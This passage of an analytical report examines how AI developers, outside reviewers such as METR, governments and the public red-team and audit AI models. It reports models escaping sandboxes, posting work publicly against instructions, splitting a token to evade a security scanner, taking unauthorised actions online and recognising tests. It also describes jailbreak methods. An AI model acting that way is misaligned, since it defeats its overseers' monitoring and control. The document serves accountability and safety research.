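The Gujarat reform relied on readings that a second team could check. A particle reading has a correct value, within some margin of error, and engineers with the same equipment could measure it again a few days later. Outsiders can similarly re-check a reported attack on an AI model, but they cannot re-check a report that testers found nothing. If a second team then finds a flaw, the first may still have been honest and careful, because even good testers miss things.

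Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. In Gujarat, pollution varied enough by itself that re-checks could test whether inspectors' reports were accurate. In AI, planted flaws could provide this test, and testers could then be paid by accuracy instead of by the number of flaws they report. Testers would still have little incentive to look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

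Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same work, whereas few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is costly. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund, as some have proposed, would reproduce only one part of the Gujarat reforms. The effect on the factories also depended on a regulator that punished bad results, so accurate reports about AI models may change little if nobody acts on them.

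The medical evidence applies most directly to what developers publish. A developer, like a drug company, often designs the test, picks the comparison and writes the conclusion. AI testers agree less than medical researchers about which outcomes to measure, so developers have more room to choose favourable ones. Sponsored trials passed the standard checks for bias, so a checklist of good methods might miss bias in a system card too. Researchers could look for it by asking independent experts to write conclusions from a system card's results alone, then comparing them with the developer's.

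Nuclear inspectors could at least see whether the attackers reached their target, and the NRC had defined how strong an attacker each plant must be able to stop. AI developers often write that definition themselves. But AI testers are easier to supervise in one respect, because a developer can record every prompt and response and let an outsider read them later, while an NRC official admitted that inspectors could not observe everything in a mock assault. An outsider reading the record could spot a half-hearted attempt more easily than a good idea that a tester chose not to try.

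The war game most resembles a red-teaming campaign run before a scheduled launch. A developer that publishes its reasons for narrowing a test could also rate how much each restriction weakens the conclusions, as Van Riper did. Readers could then judge the restrictions without guessing at the developer's motives.

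## What red-teaming campaigns on AI models have found

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate three of their four aims with OpenAI's own campaigns: DALL-E 2 for stress testing, GPT-4o for discovery and the o1 models for domain expertise. They give no example of the fourth, independent assessment. The accounts are short, and OpenAI staff presumably picked campaigns that had found something useful, but the accounts show what happened to some of the findings.

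### From image filters to laboratory protocols

DALL-E 2 had defences meant to stop it from drawing sexually explicit pictures. Testers got past them with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden content instead of naming it. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how well the stronger defences worked against synonyms the testers hadn't tried.

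The campaign for GPT-4 was broader. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 41 recruits came from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, so one campaign served discovery, domain expertise and some stress testing.

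Experts testing GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into what looks like a random string of characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could recover. It used technical safeguards and policy enforcement to reduce many of the other risks the experts found, but not all of them. It had chosen the experts' fields partly because of risks it had seen in earlier models and partly because users were interested in those fields. These criteria are sensible, but they favour dangers the company already had some reason to expect.

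Microsoft tested GPT-4 mostly with its own staff. More than 20 specialists from across the company first explored the model freely, without Microsoft's safeguards. During the development of Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, more than 50 specialists tested the product in weekly rounds with safeguards in place. They already had a list of risks from the first group, but still found new ones. In-house testers can evidently discover new risks, and open-ended testing of a model without safeguards can miss many risks in the product built on it.

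In 2023, Anthropic drew on specialist knowledge to test its models for biological weapons risks, spending more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. It taught them to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring used on its public products. The models sometimes produced accurate, detailed information at an expert's level, though not often in most of the areas studied. Anthropic used the findings to develop repeatable tests and safeguards, and began setting up a way for AI companies to report such risks to one another and to other relevant bodies.

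Expert time is scarce in these campaigns. When OpenAI (2023) invited specialists to join its Red Teaming Network, it told them they might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. To address the shortage of human testers, Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, Gopher, and used an automated scorer to pick out the harmful answers. The questions drew offensive responses at least as well as questions people had written in earlier work. But this method would have missed any harmful answer the scorer did not recognise, including one that a biosecurity expert might have spotted.

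GPT-4o's tendency to imitate its user's voice was a safety risk, because someone could use a copied voice for fraud. It was also a product fault, because the model was supposed to speak in one of a few preset voices. OpenAI built safeguards against the imitation and a test that detects when the model departs from the preset voice. It also reused the testers' recordings, which covered many voices and accents, to check whether the model's abilities and refusals stayed consistent across speakers.

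Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues do not describe what the scientists concluded or what OpenAI changed as a result. In the other examples, red teamers found a flaw and the developer fixed it. Expert judgement often informs a decision about risk instead, and readers cannot tell how much it affected that decision.

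### The system cards of late 2026

Later campaigns have involved more outside organisations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, which are stricter for Fable because anyone can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, all outside testers, examined the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

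METR tested a snapshot that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the system card. METR was therefore unlikely to underestimate the released model's research ability, which makes its view that the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's AI research somewhat more reassuring. Results from that snapshot are less helpful for predicting how the released version behaves.

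Anthropic also ran an exercise in which specialists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare earths. Thirteen people in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report in these exercises has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

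These figures are people's estimates of what they could have done unaided, which is weaker evidence than the comparison group that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. They still help identify the model's faults, because only a specialist would notice that a citation was barely relevant or an idea not really new. Ahmad and colleagues expect such faults to become harder to notice, since testers need more knowledge to judge a more capable model. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it.

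A separate Anthropic test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In most of the scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall could come from Mythos 5.2 recognising the test and behaving better because of it.

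Anthropic disclosed in its September card for Mythos 5.1 that an external partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity and decided how to describe it.

The developer also decides which outsiders take part. The UK institute had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, the first time Anthropic had left it out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons. The institute rejoined the testers two months later for Mythos 5.2, so anyone comparing the two models' cards is also comparing different groups of testers.

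OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, includes work by four outside organisations. Sequitur Research and SecureBio examined biological risks, while the UK institute and the security company Irregular examined hacking. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some of their results differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI also reported that the models had become less resistant to some jailbreaks, and that it had changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting the decline plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed, and would like more curiosity about why some scores in other tests fell.

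Much of OpenAI's testing is now automated stress testing. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many different harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI attacked the model with its latest automated attackers and retried jailbreaks from previous rounds, which is a good way to catch fixes that no longer work.

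Human testers can do more when they can inspect safeguards and test them separately. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, it received unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and the company's internal policy guidance. It could also read the reasoning of the AI misuse monitors and have some protections switched off to test others. This access was useful for stress testing, but an attacker would have had far less help, so a real weakness found this way could still be hard for anyone else to exploit.

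Google published far more pages about Gemini 4 Argon, its October release. Mowshowitz's post *Gemini 4 Argon* counts 14 in the model card and 217 in the accompanying safety and security report. The card mentions both human and automated red teaming, and reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds". The phrase shows that the model passed, but not what the thresholds were or how many attacks succeeded. The longer report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on independent external testing, and one on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

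The report was long, but its results were still hard to interpret. Mowshowitz found that some scores had no clear meaning, and accused Google of comparing Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. If that is right, the figures could all be accurate and still mislead readers.

### Failures that developers found for themselves

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of one of its models inside the company. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI learned more from this internal use than from the tests it had run beforehand.

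In one case, staff had asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, which it then used to post the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

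In another case, a security scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. The model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer judge actions one at a time, because each might look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not.

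OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

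This supports both sides of the argument about in-house testing. Outsiders who have access to a model for a few weeks would probably not get to watch it work for days on a company's real tasks. OpenAI had the access to notice the problem and the authority to stop it, and it chose to publish an embarrassing account. But its existing tests had missed the behaviour, and the model's work had reached a public website before anyone stepped in. The replay is also a limited check because it covered situations that OpenAI already knew about. The model does not always attempt the same thing twice, so some of the improvement could be luck.

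Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A developer that cared only about its next release would have had good reason to skip these tests or lower its standards afterwards.

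By contrast, OpenAI had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its experts' unease. This time it had a test and a standard for the model to meet, and it stopped the launch. Perhaps a failed test is harder to overrule than a colleague's unease, though the two problems may also have differed in seriousness. Two cases from one company aren't enough to settle this. They also can't show how often developers find a flaw and release the model anyway, because a cancelled launch is more likely to become public than a flaw that managers quietly accept.

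### Exercises open to the public

Public exercises involve a wider range of testers than a developer's internal tests, but those testers know the model less well. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, organisers invited attendees to attack language models from several companies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in 2024. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, so this too is partly an organiser's account of its own campaigns.

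The largest was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that ran online in September and October. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models, trying to get harmful food advice out of a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans out of a travel adviser, and spoilers out of a film and television guide. These tasks suited a large mixed group because most people can recognise a spoiler or an impossible itinerary, but they would be a poor way to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

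The organisers asked participants to produce as many failures as they could. This encourages effort, but it may also encourage people to repeat whatever works, as Feffer and colleagues found among testers who were short of time. If the purpose is to cover as many kinds of harm as possible, awarding points for each new kind of failure would probably work better.

The organisers then drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at an information security conference in October. The team tested office software from four companies or other owners that had applied to take part. They worked through six categories of risk from a published framework and also assessed whether those categories were useful for red teaming. The owners did not employ the testers, but participation was voluntary, so an owner that expected a bad result could have stayed away.

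A third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covered nine countries and their languages. Testers looked for cultural bias that a team working in English could easily miss. The results provided data for new benchmarks, and Singapore's government is doing further work on the weak areas the testers found.

The paper argues that in-house teams are often too uniform, favour the developer's own categories of harm and are not sufficiently blinded. Open enrolment should help with the uniformity, and a multilingual exercise probably also helps with the bias towards the developer's categories. The paper makes a good case that the public could find different flaws, but it doesn't show that they did, because it gives no count of failures for any of the three exercises and no comparison with what the developers' own teams had found in the same models.

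### A search that found almost nothing

A bug bounty also opens the search to outsiders, but pays them for the flaws they find. Anthropic used one to test Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes questions on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that the bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

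Anthropic's internal results also looked good. An automated attacker that could make 400 moves, and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it, succeeded at 5.4% of its hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple, but said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. Anthropic also reported worse results in the system card, such as weaker resistance to prompt injection, though researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* felt that it gave them little prominence under a reassuring headline.

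By the end of June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions were prompted by a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The jailbreak may have been related to one of the two techniques found in the bounty. If it was new, 100,000 attempts had failed to find an attack serious enough to lead a government to restrict the models.

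Even a carefully run bounty could miss a jailbreak that the public later finds. The attempts in this bounty took an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably automated or small variations on one another. Even independent attempts can easily miss a rare flaw. If one attempt in 100,000 would uncover a particular jailbreak, the chance that a bounty of 100,000 attempts would miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. If the public then made a million attempts of the same kind, the chance that nobody would find it is only about 0.005%. Whoever found it could publish it, and other people could then use it without searching.

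Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a program that screens for the technique and blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Neither that figure nor the 100,000 earlier attempts indicate how many other techniques would still work.

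## Outside checks of developers' own safety tests

A system card gives readers only the developer's account of how a model performed. When an outsider reviews the same claims, readers can also see where the two disagree. METR has done this several times for Anthropic's risk reports, which present the company's evidence and arguments about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic wrote the first report as a practice run in the summer of 2025 and published it that October with reviews by its own staff and by METR, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

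### The 2025 pilot

The pilot was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low because Opus 4 made too many errors on long tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done on complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

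Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and evidence behind a previous decision about how autonomous the model was. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but doubted parts of the argument. They thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad motives without writing about them in its reasoning, and might recognise a test without showing it. If so, Anthropic's monitoring and alignment tests would be less reassuring than the company claimed. METR was also unimpressed by the auditing game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, because it thought catching such a broad and easily triggered behaviour was little evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

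METR's most useful contribution may have been asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including some about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitors read this reasoning, so it matters whether training has put pressure on the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, and METR exposed it without running any test on the model.

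Anthropic also acted on many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9. Anthropic's changes improved the risk report, but a reader who compares the two published documents will underestimate how much the company and its reviewers initially disagreed.

The review gives much less protection against a developer that tries to game it. METR was critiquing Anthropic's case rather than building its own, so it depended on what the company chose to show. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. It had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single volunteer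 would be unlikely to expose a deliberate deception, especially if only a few colleagues knew about it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR was much more critical of another report on the same model, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low in any field. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

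Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model and could not settle this question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It gave METR the survey questions, some information about how it had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it, their answers would not have shown that the risk was very low.

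Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) points out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

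METR considered the follow-up a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But contacting only the people with alarming answers can distort a survey even if nobody is pressured. If three of those five people and three of the other eleven had misread the question, the follow-up would correct the mistakes that made the model look capable but leave the ones that made it look weak.

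The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's broader objection to the argument was that AI could dangerously speed up AI research without fully replacing anyone, for example if it did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

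METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Judging Anthropic's testing by whether its conclusion was right would have missed how weak the support for it was.

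METR published two versions of this review in May. One covers the report as METR received it. The other assumes that Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements, as METR expected. Readers can compare the two versions to see what METR changed, which was harder in the pilot. Neither correction deals with the coarse answer options or the gap in the argument. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

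### The August 2026 report, in public and in private

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report separately, with very different access for each. The first section covers misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of its case on eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. METR made small changes after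 hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

For the second section, on automated research, METR could compare the public report with a private version and much of the data behind it. Four METR researchers spent about 11 weeks on the wider investigation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

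METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

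Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

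The public wording may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. METR later estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic conveyed the uncertainty in its private report but gave the more reassuring interpretation in its public one. Similarly, the conclusions of sponsored drug trials agree with the trials' own results less often than those of other trials do.

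Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the company's redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a finding depended on something they could not see.

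Other outsiders could not fully check METR's review of Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's public report in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, but it might have written something different if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation.

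### What a disagreement can show

These disagreements are not necessarily signs of bias. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Two honest groups can therefore disagree about the same data. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

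The two sides may also have different evidence. When METR assessed Opus 4.6 in the spring, it could draw on evidence from months of public use, which Anthropic did not have in February. They may disagree about how much evidence is enough, as they did over the survey, and reviewers may have an incentive to find fault.

The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the employee survey and Anthropic's description of it, METR flagged at least five features that could make Opus 4.6 look safer: the answer options, the wording, the selective follow-up, the miscounted answer and the missing word "modest". If each feature had been equally likely to make the model look safer or more dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of all five making it look safer would be 1 in 32.

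That calculation exaggerates the evidence of bias. The five features are not independent, since they come from a single survey and probably from a small group of people. METR was also looking for reasons why the risk might be higher than Anthropic claimed, so it was less likely to record errors that overstated the risk. A fairer test would ask reviewers to list both kinds of error. Even a real bias could come from ordinary belief in one's own work rather than concern for the company's profits.

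Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If it has, a developer and an outsider who both rely on those benchmarks could reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Four companies at once

METR has also assessed several companies with a single process. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to write a private report for each company, then a public one about all four.

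METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

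The assessment covered a fixed period and was not tied to the launch of a particular model, so it avoided some of the pressure of a release date. The companies could redact their own non-public information from the public report but had no right to approve it. But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

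METR also described how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may have been necessary to get all four companies to take part, but it deprived readers of one of the main benefits of examining them in the same way.

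In separate exercises in 2026, outsiders who tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents found gaps that the companies' own tests had missed, according to METR.

### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its own models to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

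OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions meant to provoke invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more things up. Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

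A rival developer has the skills and computing power to test a model thoroughly. It is more independent than a contractor whose next job depends on the model's developer, in that it has no financial reason to want the model to pass. But it sells a competing product, so it could gain from making the other company's model look bad. When the two companies test each other's models at the same time, that may encourage both to be polite. Both may also want to show governments that the industry can check itself.

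These interests conflict, so the most believable results are those that favoured the competitor, such as Anthropic's praise for o3. A company's tests may still have favoured its own models, because it has often trained them to avoid the failures those tests measure.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a competitor's model answers 90 and gets 40 right and 50 wrong. Each developer could honestly report that its own model did better, the first by counting wrong answers and the second by counting right ones.

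### Prompts that the developer cannot see

In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the test prompts and so could not train on them. An outsider can reuse a hidden test like this on later versions of a model or on other companies' models.

Secret prompts give engineers less to work from and make errors in the test harder to correct. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for dating-app tips among supposedly harmful prompts, and a developer who cannot see the prompts cannot point out a mistake like that. Testers also need a way besides secrecy to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public will use, since a developer could supply a more cautious version by mistake or on purpose.

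### What government testers found

Government testers have often worked with developers to fix problems as they found them. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that in some circumstances could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work they produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. With less time, the testers might have reported the flaws as harmless.

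The UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, beginning in May 2025 and continuing through the launch of GPT-5 that August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed its product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account first. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

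OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into three other campaigns to test these safeguards. It did not report how many of the institute's findings had also turned up in those campaigns. With that number, readers could tell how much the government testers had added and better estimate how many weaknesses remained.

Anthropic described similar work with both governments in September 2025. Government testers had found several weaknesses in its safeguards, and one of these weaknesses led the company to restructure the safeguards.

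On 4 August 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test of its hacking abilities. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during an outside company's tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet.

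Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. Outside testing therefore showed how much damage known tendencies could do, rather than uncovering new ones. Anthropic tightened its security and, as Cotra notes, reported slowing part of its training to improve safety.

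Anthropic had found the three earlier cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of its models' work, and it then arranged for METR to examine the incidents. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed. It included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

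The prospect of an outside review had exposed a gap before it began. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and AI judges sometimes overlook harmful behaviour by models in their own family. Checking a sample by hand would help only a little. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 470 million records that the first scan passed over and found no break-ins, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 470,000 records. They would learn more by planting realistic break-ins among the records and counting how many the search caught.

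## Interviews with red teamers and reviews of published reports

Researchers have to talk to testers to learn about pressures that even a full record of a test wouldn't show, such as a manager asking them to go easy. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They found the first participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. Five were university researchers, two worked for firms that other companies hire to test their systems, and most of the rest tested products for their own employers. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year.

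Ren and colleagues name three organisational dynamics that hinder red teaming: resistance to unwelcome findings, inertia, and "mediocracy", by which they mean doing just enough to avoid trouble.

### When testing comes last

Red teaming often meets resistance because it is scheduled late. Eleven participants said that it began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and can delay the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

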